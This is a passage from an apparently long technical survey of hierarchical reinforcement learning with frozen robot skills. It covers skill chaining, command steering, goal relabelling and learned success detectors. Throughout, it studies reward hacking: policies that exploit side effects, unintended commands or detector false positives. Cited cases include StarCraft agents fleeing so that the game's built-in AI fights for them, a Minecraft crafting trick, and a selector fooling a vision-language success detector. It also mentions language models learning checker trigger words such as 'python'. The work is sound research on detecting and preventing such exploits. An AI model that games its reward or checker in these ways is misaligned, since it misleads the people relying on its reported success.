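The first term rewards progress on the assembly step, and the second rewards similarity to demonstrations. The last term, the end-state regulariser, is zero unless the step has succeeded in state s′, and it is larger when s′ resembles a state from which the next skill has succeeded. A skill that attaches a leg but scatters the other legs should earn less than one that leaves them in place. The method is adversarial because D learns to distinguish end states from good starts, while the skill learns to make them hard to distinguish.

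The regulariser raised the success rate from 59% to 87% on the table and from 0% to 56% on the chair. Policy sequencing had learned the chair's first three steps but not the fourth. The methods that trained without this kind of chaining all completed less than one part per episode on average. The paper also reports average progress, counting a quarter for each attached part, and policy sequencing scores 0.77 on the chair. That seems inconsistent with a success rate of zero, since an episode that never attaches the fourth part can't score above 0.75. The regulariser improves both measures, but the increase from 0% may overstate its advantage.

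Plots of the end states support the explanation. As training went on, the end states of the chair's third skill spread out under policy sequencing but became more tightly grouped when the regulariser was used. The arm returned to its initial pose after each part, so the remaining mismatch was mainly in the furniture.

### Joining skills without retraining them

Adversarial skill chaining changes the skills, so it doesn't suit a library that has to stay frozen. Such a library can instead use a transition policy, an extra policy that runs between two fixed skills and brings the robot from the end of one to a suitable start for the other. Lee, Lim and others developed this approach in 2019, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when something outside the robot has to change, or when the end state is too far from any suitable start. The first limit was serious in the kitchen experiments,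 where putting the arm back did almost nothing. *LodeStar* (2025), which calls these mismatches "hand-off" failures, adds that a closely related transition-policy method depends on random exploration and works only with simple, predefined primitives.

Work since 2025 has continued along both lines. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) stays close to policy sequencing. It trains a skill, saves the complete simulator state at the end of each successful run, and starts the next skill's training from randomly chosen saved states. *SkillWeave* (2026) instead adjusts the last part of a skill while the robot is running. It compares possible endpoints with the demonstrated starts of the next skill and steers towards a close match, but stops steering after a time limit if no match is within reach.

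Wagh and colleagues combined their drawer skill with a monitor that detects when progress has stopped, and with extra training for the skills that follow. This raised the success rate on the ten difficult chains from 7.6% to 26.5%. Returning the arm to its home position and trying again, with the same number of attempts allowed, reached 12.9%. The improvement over the original skills was only just significant (p = 0.047), and neither the drawer skill nor the extra training produced a significant improvement without the other.

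These papers treat the mismatch as an obstacle, because a bad end state makes the robot fail to complete a given sequence of steps. The papers are good evidence that frozen skills leave behind states their designers didn't plan for. They don't show a high-level policy choosing skills to reach those states, because the designers have mostly fixed the order of the skills in advance.

### When a side effect earns reward

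A skill's bad end states and side effects can be useful to a high-level policy that learns from a task reward. The value of calling a skill depends on the task reward that follows, regardless of whether the skill achieved its own goal. A grasp that misses an object but pushes it somewhere useful is therefore as valuable as a push that moves it to the same place.

*Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that a robot can learn to choose an action solely for how it moves objects. The robot had to pick up tightly packed objects using two preprogrammed motions, a 10 cm push and a grasp from above. Neural networks learned which motion to use, and where. In a version that rewarded only successful grasps, the robot still learned to push objects apart so that it could grasp them later, and 70 to 80%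 of its grasps succeeded. In *Learning Extrinsic Dexterity with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives* (Yang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023), a robot used hierarchical reinforcement learning to pick up boxes that its gripper couldn't grasp in their starting position. It learned to turn a box, using contact with the surroundings, until it could grasp it.

The designers wanted both of these results, so neither is an exploit. But the same learning process can also favour results that a designer would reject. Here are some invented examples:

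- **A failed grasp as a push.** A robot has to move a wide box of eggs 9 cm to the back of a shelf, and its library has no push skill. The box is too wide for the gripper, so every grasp fails and knocks the box back 3 cm. Three failed grasps earn the task reward. In a test of the grasp skill on this box, the success rate would be zero.
- **Dragging.** A glass stands on a mat, out of reach. The high-level policy calls the pull skill on the mat, which brings the glass closer along with everything else on the mat. If the reward checks only the position of the glass, it doesn't matter what falls over.
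- **Blocking.** A robot has to keep a can from rolling off a table. Its carry skill often drops heavy loads, and a toolbox dropped in the can's path stops it. The policy learns to call the carry skill because it drops things.

A jammed object can even pass a check that requires the result to last. Suppose a robot has to hang a mug on a hook, and the check requires the mug to stay within 3 cm of the hook for one second after the gripper opens. This rejects a mug that swings past the hook, but it can accept one that is stuck there. If the place skill gets the handle over the hook 60% of the time when it approaches from the front, and wedges the mug between the hook and the wall 90% of the time when it approaches from the side, training favours the side approach, even though the wedged mug falls when somebody opens the cupboard door.

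A jam is most useful to the policy at the end of a task. If a later skill had to lift the mug off the hook before the robot earned its reward, wedging the mug would be a poor choice unless that skill could free it.

### Penalties from the skill's own training

Engineers often train a skill with penalties, for instance for using too much force or disturbing other objects. Wagh and colleagues penalized their drawer skill for disturbing objects other than its target. Such a penalty shapes the skill's parameters, but it doesn't automatically become part of the reward for a policy that calls the skill later. Write g for the reward for doing the skill's own job, c for the disturbance it causes, λ for the size of the penalty and r for the task reward. The two stages of training then maximize different totals:

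$$J_{\text{skill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(g_t-\lambda c_t)\Big],\qquad J_{\text{high}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The second total omits the disturbance c. The penalty still has some effect, because a frozen skill that learned to move gently will keep doing so in the states where it was trained. But the high-level policy can call the skill from unfamiliar states, where it may bump into things. If a bump helps complete the task, training reinforces the call.

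The high-level policy can also cause a lot of damage by repeatedly calling a skill that does only a little each time. Suppose that in its own training, a skill receives a reward of 1 for doing its job and a penalty of 0.05 for the disturbance it causes, so the reward easily outweighs the penalty. If a high-level policy then calls the skill 30 times to earn a task reward of 1, the same penalty would total 1.5, more than the task reward. But the task reward doesn't include that penalty. Discounting discourages long sequences of calls, but equally for gentle and rough skills.

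The end-state bonus in adversarial skill chaining has a similar limit, because it trains a skill to end in states that suit one particular next skill. If engineers froze those skills and let a new high-level policy call them in any order, that policy would have no incentive to avoid bad end states unless they reduced its own reward.

Designers can put a term about the use of skills directly into the high-level policy's reward. Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu (2021), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks*, trained a policy to choose among hand-written skills such as reaching, grasping and pushing, and to set the target of each. Their reward includes a score for aiming at a sensible place:

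$$1-\tanh(\max(d-\tau,0))$$

Here d is the distance from the target to the nearest relevant object and τ is a tolerance. Nasiriany and colleagues added the score to speed up exploration, and without it the agent failed to learn a pick-and-place task. The score would also discourage some exploits, such as reaching into empty space to sweep something aside with the arm. But it depends only on where the robot aims, so aiming at an object the robot is supposed to grasp earns the full score even if the grasp fails and pushes the box of eggs.

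### Documented cases

Clear reports of a high-level policy exploiting the side effects of frozen robot skills are hard to find. The swimmer that turned by pushing against maze walls used frozen skills in this way, but its designers didn't object to the behavior. The closest other cases lack either frozen skills or a high-level policy trained on a task reward.

One example comes from a baseline that Zeng and colleagues tested in simulation with 30 objects. It always chose the push or grasp with the highest predicted chance of immediate success, and a push counted as successful if it visibly changed the scene. The baseline picked up all the objects in only 54.5% of runs, compared with 90.9% for a version that could only grasp. Zeng and colleagues think this was probably because it kept pushing objects until they left the workspace. Those pushes counted as successes in training but worked against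 the real task of picking up every object. The motions were preprogrammed, and the baseline learned from success labels without planning for future reward. A long-term planner rewarded simply for an empty workspace could have fully solved its task by pushing everything out.

Dharna and colleagues report a case in which learning agents benefited from a controller they hadn't trained. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit in an army. During early experiments without intermediate rewards, the agents learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game then handed their units to its built-in AI, which fought quite well. The researchers saw the reward rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The developers fixed this by changing the rules at the boundary. These agents had no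 library of skills and left the area by moving their units, but a robot that switches to a backup controller after a fault could have the same weakness, because a skill that causes the fault becomes valuable if the backup is good at the task.

In another case from the collection, agents played hide-and-seek in a simulator with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers could use the ramps to climb over walls. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the outer wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. As in the blocking example, the hiders benefited from where an object ended up, but here the flaw was in the simulated physics.

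The closest example of an end state that passes a check but is useless for the next step comes from Minecraft. OpenAI researchers pretrained an agent on videos of people playing the game, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. If a player clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory, but the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The agent received rewards for these items too. It learned the trick for crafting tables, which left it without a working table on which to make a pickaxe. An agent pretrained only on the first few minutes of play didn't learn the trick, and the researchers suggest that it had a stronger tendency to craft basic items properly. Further training had changed the pretrained network itself, so this wasn't a frozen skill. Dharna and colleagues explain that an agent that succeeds often enough at making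 advanced items has a reason to give up the trick, because using it means missing the larger rewards that come later.

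## Giving a skill commands it was not trained to follow

Many frozen skills take a continuous command, such as a target position for a hand or a vector that selects a way of moving, so the high-level policy can use a skill in far more ways than engineers can test. The swimmer's high-level policy chose among six codes, and a person could watch the movements they produced in a few minutes, but BFM-Zero, a recent controller for a humanoid robot, takes a command of 256 numbers.

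A high-level policy typically learns which commands to give by varying them at random and shifting towards those that earn more reward. This process doesn't distinguish commands the skill was trained to follow from those it wasn't. If the skill lurches forwards in response to an unfamiliar command, and the lurch helps earn the task reward, the high-level policy learns to give that command more often. Familiar commands can also have unfamiliar effects when they arrive in a new order or change too quickly.

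### Keeping a character's movements natural

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) dealt with both problems in *ASE* (adversarial skill embeddings), using a controller for a simulated gladiator with a sword and shield. They pretrained the controller on 187 clips of human movement, about 30 minutes in total. Pretraining covered roughly ten years of simulated time and took about ten days on a single GPU.

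The command is a latent vector z, a list of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. The controller's reward in pretraining gave the numbers a meaning:

$$r_t=-\log\big(1-D(s_t,s_{t+1})\big)+\beta\log q(z_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discriminator D is a network that estimates the probability that a movement from one state to the next came from the clips rather than the controller, so the first term rewards movements that resemble the clips. The network q predicts the command from the movement, so the second term rewards the controller for responding to different commands with distinguishable movements. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

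Latent vectors are often drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which has no outer limit. Peng and colleagues point out that a high-level policy could then pick vectors far from the centre and get unnatural motion. They instead restricted the vectors to the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Their high-level policy can output a vector of any length, but the system rescales it to length 1 before passing it to the controller.

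The sphere limits which commands a high-level policy can give, but not how much they change from one to the next. In pretraining, the controller kept each random command for multiple time steps before receiving another. After Peng and colleagues froze the controller, a high-level policy for each new task chose a command six times a second. When consecutive commands differed drastically, the character kept switching skills, and its movement was jittery and unnatural.

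Peng and colleagues reduced the jitter by reusing the discriminator from pretraining. The reward for the high-level policy became

$$r_t=w_G\,r^G(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},g)-w_S\log\big(1-D(s_t,s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here r<sup>G</sup> is the task reward for goal g, and the last term is a style reward for moving like the people in the clips. The weights w<sub>G</sub> and w<sub>S</sub> were 0.9 and 0.1. If, for example, D rose from 0.5 to 0.9 when the character stopped jittering, the style term would rise by 0.16 per step. Jittering would then have to add about 0.18 per step to the task reward to be worthwhile. Peng and colleagues show the improvement in side-by-side videos and note that the controller still occasionally jitters or jerks.

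The jitter may not have been an exploit. Peng and colleagues don't report that it raised the task reward, and a policy can jitter because its reward doesn't penalize it.

The style reward could have introduced an exploit of its own. The discriminator stayed fixed while the high-level policy trained, so the policy had plenty of time to find unnatural movements that the discriminator mistakenly scored as natural. Researchers had often seen this happen with fixed discriminators. But Peng and colleagues observed that the frozen controller restricted the character's movements enough to largely eliminate the problem, though they report no measurement of the effect. This makes sense because a flat policy can set the joints to produce any motion that the discriminator scores highly, while the high-level policy can use only motions that the controller will produce.

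The controller also ruled out some motions that earned more task reward. Peng and colleagues compared it with flat policies trained from scratch, scoring each from 0 to 1 on the task reward:

| Task | Flat policy | Frozen ASE controller |
|---|---|---|
| Put the sword tip at a target | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Move at a set speed | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Move one way while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 |
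| Knock over an object with the sword | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The flat policies often got their higher scores through unnatural behaviour, such as propelling the character at the target with energetic, erratic movements.

The discriminator receives information only about the character's body and equipment, so a natural-looking sword swing scores just as well if it hits the wrong object. In the knocking-over task, the reward depends on how far the target has tipped, so running into it could work as well as a sword stroke. Peng and colleagues addressed this with a separate rule that ends the episode if any part of the character except the sword touches the target.

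### Using a diffusion policy's noise as a command

Some frozen skills have an input that engineers never meant as a command. A diffusion policy, for example, produces an action by refining random noise over several steps with a neural network. If the refinement adds no further randomness, the starting noise and the robot's observations determine the action. A high-level policy can then control the skill by supplying the starting noise, either choosing any noise or picking from a short list of fixed noise sequences.

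A high-level policy that chooses a skill's noise input can control behavior that would otherwise occur by chance. In an invented example, a skill for putting a cup in a drawer was trained on demonstrations in which the operator occasionally bumped the drawer shut with an elbow. With random noise, the skill reproduces the bump in 1% of runs, so a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. But if a closed drawer earns the task reward and the high-level policy finds noise that triggers the bump, the policy can make the robot bump the drawer shut every time.

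To keep the noise within the range seen in training, a designer has to limit the length of the whole noise vector as well as its individual numbers. Suppose the skill plans 16 actions at a time for an arm with seven joints, so the noise consists of 112 numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The length of this vector is nearly always between 8 and 13. If the high-level policy can set each number anywhere from −3 to 3, it can produce a vector of length 32, which could not plausibly have appeared in training even though each of its numbers could have. Rescaling the vector to a typical length, as ASE does with its commands, would solve this problem, though some directions might still produce rare behaviour.

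Recent work on steering frozen generative policies doesn't document exploits of this kind. The closest methods that *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) discusses are FlowDAgger, UniSteer and Flow Reversal Steering, which convert corrections from a person or a vision-language model into noise. These corrections carry information about what somebody wants the robot to do, which a sparse task reward mostly lacks.

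### Searching a frozen humanoid controller

Swaminathan and colleagues searched for commands that would make frozen controllers do things far outside their training. Their main experiments used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid controlled by BFM-Zero, which had learned whole-body movement without practice at handling objects. The tasks were to climb over a hurdle, lift a sliding shutter and go under it, and open a door while carrying a cube.

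The designers divided each task into between five and ten physical effects, such as getting both palms under the shutter and then lifting it. Each effect had a score for measuring progress and a condition for deciding when the robot had achieved it. The search then repeated these steps:

1. It proposed many small changes to the targets of the robot's 29 joints.
2. It converted each proposal into a change in the command.
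3. It simulated the frozen controller's response for 40 control steps, or 0.8 seconds, from a saved state.
4. It kept the command with the best score, ran it for 20 steps and started again from the new state.

Each decision involved 1,024 candidates in four rounds, and each round sampled around the best candidates of the one before.

The conversion in step 2 uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the joint targets respond to small changes in the command. For a desired change Δu in the joint targets, the method finds the command change Δz that minimises

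$$\|J\Delta z-\Delta u\|^2+\lambda^2\|\Delta z\|^2$$

The first term favours a close match to the desired change, and the second discourages large changes in the command. Without this conversion, random changes to the command move the robot strongly in a few ways and barely at all in others, which makes precise contact hard to find. After each change, the method rescales the command to the sphere on which BFM-Zero's commands lie. The main things new to the controller were the sequence of commands and the objects in the robot's way.

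Swaminathan and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds that they hadn't used while designing the tasks. Here are the numbers of runs that completed every effect:

| Search method | Hurdle | Shutter | Door with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Jacobian Steer | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Random changes to the command | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Corrections added to the joint targets | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The hurdle results were too close to separate the methods statistically. In a second experiment, the search could retry failed effects, and each candidate had to work under varied friction, weight and motor strength. Latent Jacobian Steer then completed all 30 runs, compared with 22 for the best alternative.

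Its movements were also smoother than those of the method that corrected the joints directly. On the 65 effects that both completed, its median mechanical power was 1.59 watts per kilogram of body weight, compared with 2.61. Its joint jerk, a measure of sudden changes in motion, was less than half as high, and its feet slipped much less. BFM-Zero's own motion discriminator rated its movements as more human-like on 57 of the 65 effects. These results are evidence for staying within the controller's command space, but they come from a comparison of two search methods and don't show that either moved as well as a person.

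Adding the discriminator to the hurdle scores, much as ASE adds a style reward, made the crossing calmer and cut mechanical power by about 30%. But only eight of ten runs finished, compared with all ten without the discriminator, and the median search time rose from 461 to 688 seconds.

Swaminathan and colleagues also steered the frozen ASE gladiator, which opened a door and jumped across a gap. Another humanoid controller, SONIC, was harder to steer. In its best run, the humanoid raised the shutter to 0.415 m, short of the required 0.75 m, and then collapsed into a low, unstable posture. The behaviour a search can find therefore depends heavily on the frozen controller.

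These results all came from a search, not a trained high-level policy. The search used exact measurements from the simulator and could return to saved states, and its scores gave much more guidance than a sparse reward. Swaminathan and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on one seed of the shutter task. It completed none of the first four effects in 1.3 million training steps, whether it chose commands directly or through the Jacobian. The test was small, but it suggests that a frozen controller can have capabilities that are hard for a high-level policy to learn to use.

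### Useful reuse or exploitation

Opening a door with a cube is far from anything BFM-Zero practised, but it isn't an exploit, because the designers asked for it.

The shutter task shows how much a run's success depends on which effects the designers check. In the best run of the method that corrected the joints directly, the robot crawled under the shutter with its torso on the floor and never stood up. Swaminathan and colleagues say that it "hacks the task". The run still satisfied the first four of the five effects, including getting the whole body clear of the shutter, and failed only the last, standing up on the far side. If the designers had left out that last effect, the run would have counted as a complete success.

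Swaminathan and colleagues found other gaps by watching test runs and revising the conditions. They warn that if a condition is missing, a search can exploit the gap and improve its score through an unintended movement. For the hurdle, they specified that a hand had to press on the top surface, so that friction against the side wouldn't count as support. Writing and revising the effects took less than five hours per task. A person would have to do similar work for a trained high-level policy and keep watching as the policy found new commands.

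As with the swimmer that pushed against the maze walls, the verdict could change on a physical robot, where jerky movements wear out the joints.

### Goals that stop meaning what they say

A goal-reaching skill's command describes the state the skill should bring about, but the high-level policy, which researchers often call the manager in this setting, can use that command for some other effect. Swaminathan and colleagues did something like this with a frozen skill that controlled a robot hand. The skill's command was a target position and orientation for an object, but they treated it loosely as a variable for steering the hand. Their method completed 31 of 40 assembly runs, while a search that directly varied the six goal coordinates completed 21.

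A manager can learn to use a position goal to control force. Suppose a robot has to close a suitcase and earns a reward when the latch clicks. Its frozen reaching skill moves the hand to a commanded point and presses 4 newtons harder for every centimetre the hand falls short. The latch needs 60 newtons to close. The manager learns to set a goal 15 cm below the surface of the lid, which the hand can't reach, so the hand presses on the lid with 60 newtons.

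Most designers would accept that, unless the suitcase held something fragile, such as a laptop. But the robot's behaviour is now hard to predict from the goal. If engineers replace the skill with a stiffer one that presses 8 newtons harder per centimetre, the same goal produces 120 newtons. A safety rule that checks only goals can also fail. It might reject any goal within 20 cm of a vase but accept a goal 50 cm behind it, even though the arm would hit the vase on the way.

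Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO, an influential method with this kind of manager. Every few steps, HIRO's manager sets a goal g, which is a desired change in the state. The low-level policy receives the reward

$$-\|s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\|$$

so it earns more by getting closer to the target. The manager's reward comes only from the task. Missing a goal costs the manager nothing unless it also reduces the task reward, and two goals that lead to the same actions are equally valuable to it.

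*Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) plots HIRO's goals alongside the paths of a simulated ant-like robot. Luo and colleagues found that HIRO's high-level policy had to set distant goals to guide the low-level policy. This supports the idea that a goal can serve as a direction to move in instead of a destination. But HIRO trains both levels, so the result isn't evidence about a frozen skill, and Luo and colleagues treat the distant goals as a sign of inefficient exploration.

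### Relabelling and subgoal testing

Training both levels makes old experience misleading, because the low-level policy's response to a goal changes. HIRO corrects for this by relabelling, or replacing the goal in an old record. Suppose the record shows that the low-level policy was given a goal 4 metres ahead and walked at 1 metre per second. After more training, the policy walks at that speed when the goal is 2 metres ahead. HIRO changes the recorded goal to 2 metres so that it fits the recorded actions again.

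To choose the new goal, HIRO compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals centred on that change. It picks the one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current low-level policy. For a policy μ with Gaussian exploration noise, that is approximately the goal g̃ with the highest value of

$$-\tfrac12\sum_i\|a_i-\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\|^2$$

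where a<sub>i</sub> are the recorded actions. This keeps the manager's experience consistent without requiring the robot to reach its goals. An unreachable goal that reliably produces useful actions can stay in the record. With a frozen skill, there is little for this kind of relabelling to correct.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) develops hierarchical actor-critic, which relabels goals differently. If the manager sets state A as the goal but the low-level policy ends in state B, the method stores a record in which the manager's goal was B. The manager thus trains as though the low-level policy always reached its goals. Other relabelled records train the low-level policy to reach B, which should gradually make that assumption true.

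The manager can't learn from those records that A was a bad request. The method therefore adds subgoal testing. If the current low-level policy can't reach a goal within a set number of attempts, the manager gets an extra record that penalizes it for choosing that goal. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) also adopts subgoal testing.

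With a frozen skill, the relabelling could mislead the manager. Suppose the manager sends a walking skill towards a doorway, but the robot trips and lands at the foot of some stairs. From the relabelled record, the manager could learn that asking for the foot of the stairs is a good way to get there. If the skill never learned to go down stairs, it may fail when the manager tries this, and it gets no further training that could fix the problem. Subgoal testing would still help, because its penalty trains only the manager. It would also discourage the suitcase trick, since the hand never reaches the point below the lid.

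Comparisons of the two methods have had mixed results. Levy and colleagues report that hierarchical actor-critic outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's style of relabelling worked better in a U-shaped maze, averaged over five runs. Both comparisons measured performance, not whether goals keep their meaning.

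### Choosing goals a skill can reach

Later methods take more account of what the low-level policy can do. Luo and colleagues measure reachability by dividing the distance left at the end of an attempt by the distance at the start, so lower is better. Their method penalizes both the manager and the low-level policy for high ratios. With a frozen skill, only the manager's penalty could be used.

A robot can score well on this ratio without reaching the goal. In an example from the paper, an attempt that starts 10 units away and ends 3 units away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 for an attempt that starts 5 units away and ends 2 units away. The suitcase trick would also score well. If the hand starts 30 cm above the lid and the goal is 15 cm below it, the distance falls from 45 cm to 15 cm when the hand reaches the lid, a ratio of 0.33.

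*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) argues that conventional hindsight relabelling often fails to correct infeasible goals. It uses failed and partly successful attempts to separate unreachable goals from acceptable ones, and adjusts the estimated cost of a route when the low-level policy fails along it. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a distant goal and repeatedly replaces it with a closer one until it estimates that the low-level policy can reach the goal. Such estimates are harder to make while the low-level policy is still changing. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2025) addresses this by having the manager account for its own uncertainty when it generates goals.

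Freezing the skill removes this difficulty, since engineers can measure once which goals it reaches and from where. They could then restrict the manager to those goals, much as they could penalize it for straying from the skill choices seen in pretraining. The goals would more reliably describe what the robot will do, but the robot could no longer close the suitcase unless the engineers gave it another way to press.

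## Fooling learned success detectors

In most of the examples so far, a sensor or a rule in the simulator decided whether the robot earned its reward. Many real tasks have no such check, so engineers train a success detector that works from camera images. Any detector will sometimes score a failure as a success, and a high-level policy trained on those scores can learn to cause that mistake repeatedly.

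### How engineers train and use a detector

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a detector of the same name on more than a million recordings of robots and people doing tasks. They started from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input. Robometer receives a written instruction and eight frames of video, and for each frame t it outputs a probability p<sub>t</sub> that the task is complete. The training target s<sub>t</sub> is 1 for frames that show the finished task and 0 for earlier ones. Training minimises

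$$-\sum_t\big[w_1 s_t\log p_t+w_0(1-s_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

where the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>0</sub> make up for the shortage of finished frames.

Operators often kept recording after finishing the task. Liang and colleagues therefore inspected ten recordings from each source, marked when the task was complete, and set one cutoff for the whole source. They left out the frames just before the cutoff, which are often ambiguous. Robometer learned what the end of a successful recording looks like, without direct measurement of whether a drawer was open or a cup was upright.

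A detector can both provide the reward and end a skill or an episode. Robometer did both in an experiment where a policy learned to steer π0, a frozen pretrained robot model, through its noise input. The policy earned reward for predicted progress. When the success probability rose above 0.6, the system recorded a success and ended the episode. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the robot's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table had risen from 20% to 85%.

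With another detector, RoboReward, used instead, the success rate reached only 55%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, and the second stage started when the detector registered success in the first. The frozen model alone succeeded 20% of the time. Training with Robometer raised that to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. A false positive does extra harm in such a sequence because the robot may go on to cover an empty pot.

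### Which false positives a policy can exploit

Errors that occur at random mostly just slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the automatic checks that pay rewards to language models in training. They write ρ<sup>+</sup> for the chance that a check accepts a failure and ρ<sup>−</sup> for the chance that it rejects a success. If nothing else about the behaviour affects those chances, the average reward is

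$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^*$$

where r* is 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure. A check that accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes pays 0.1 on average for a failure and 0.8 for a success. Training still favours success, but the difference in reward is 0.7 instead of 1.

A systematic false positive depends on some property of the behaviour, and a policy can learn to produce that property if it does so often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the check gave false positives for the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean check. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it added too little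 reward. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training.

A high-level policy with frozen skills can exploit only the detector errors that those skills can trigger. Suppose a detector wrongly reports success whenever the gripper hides a tray from the camera. If every skill keeps the arm behind the tray, no sequence of calls can trigger the error, so it is harmless. If the engineers then add a skill for wiping the front of the tray, a single call may trigger it.

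The rate of false positives is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot on two tasks, transferring a cube and inserting a peg. Small random changes to the objects' positions and friction caused some attempts to fail. A simple check based on the robot's joint data labeled episodes as successful. Of 500 episodes labeled successful in each task, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had actually failed. These rates are high, but the robot followed a scripted controller, so no policy could learn to repeat the failures.

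Bedi then trained a second set of detectors to find these false successes. On held-out episodes, a detector that used joint velocities caught 97% of them in the cube task and 65% in the peg task. One that used the object's position and size in the final camera image caught 99% and 94%. Bedi considers the joint-velocity results optimistic because the simulated sensors had no noise. The velocity differences were around one part in a thousand, so noise on a real robot would hide them. The cube failures were also easy to detect because they changed the load on the arm. Cameras can catch failures that joint readings miss, which is one reason to use visual detectors despite their errors.

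### Early work on classifiers as rewards

Roboticists encountered false positives well before the current detectors existed. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a policy exploits a classifier that supplies its reward. The policy reaches states unlike those in the classifier's training data, which the classifier wrongly labels as successes. To rule this out in advance, engineers would need examples of failure from the entire range of possible states.

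Singh and colleagues combined two remedies. The first was VICE, a 2018 method that keeps adding states the policy has visited to the classifier's examples of failure. The second was to have the robot show the user, at regular intervals, the unlabelled state with the highest predicted probability of success and ask whether the task had been completed. They chose this state instead of the one the classifier was least sure about, because only a state that the classifier scores as a success can be a false positive. The user provided 80 example images of success per task and answered between 25 and 75 questions.

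They tested the methods on a real robot arm, with ten trials for each result:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The scores of zero with the fixed classifier are consistent with exploitation but don't prove it, because a policy can also fail when its reward gives too little guidance. On a simulated door-opening task, even policies trained with a correct sparse reward failed in almost every run. The policies in these experiments also controlled the arm directly, without frozen skills.

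Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, looked for false positives before deploying an agent. Their method, ReQueST, uses a learned model of the environment to construct behaviour τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

The search for false positives looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward, J. The second term in its objective, weighted by λ, favours behaviour that is likely under the environment model. This keeps the search close to what an agent could actually produce. A user then labels the behaviour the search finds, and the reward model trains on the labels. Other searches look for uncertain, low-reward or novel behaviour.

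In a navigation test with simulated users, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. If the skill library is frozen, engineers could run a similar search over sequences of skill calls. This search would find only the false positives that those skills can trigger.

### A selector that learned to open the wrong drawer

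*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Luo, Ji and colleagues, who studied reachable goals) documents an exploit that uses a frozen policy. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An execution succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the execution fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further, it counts as a wrong-drawer failure. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the success detector never receives.

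A frozen diffusion policy moves the robot. At the start of each episode, a selector picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy, without any information about the scene. At first it picks all 24 equally often, and training shifts it towards the sequences that earn more reward. The reward is Robometer's success probability at the last of eight video frames.

In one run, Luo and colleagues trained the selector with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each execution with a few others. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 12 of 64 test executions and had 8 wrong-drawer failures. After training, it had 4 successes and 54 wrong-drawer failures, but the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. When the same selector was trained on the simulator's measure of task completion instead, the robot had 54 successes and one wrong-drawer failure, but the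 average Robometer score was lower, at 0.62.

The frozen policy was therefore able to do the task, but the detector gave a higher reward for opening the wrong drawer. This meets the standard for a documented exploit because the measured reward was high and separate evidence showed that the robot failed. However, the selector makes only one choice per episode and doesn't chain skills, so the experiment doesn't show how errors build up over a sequence.

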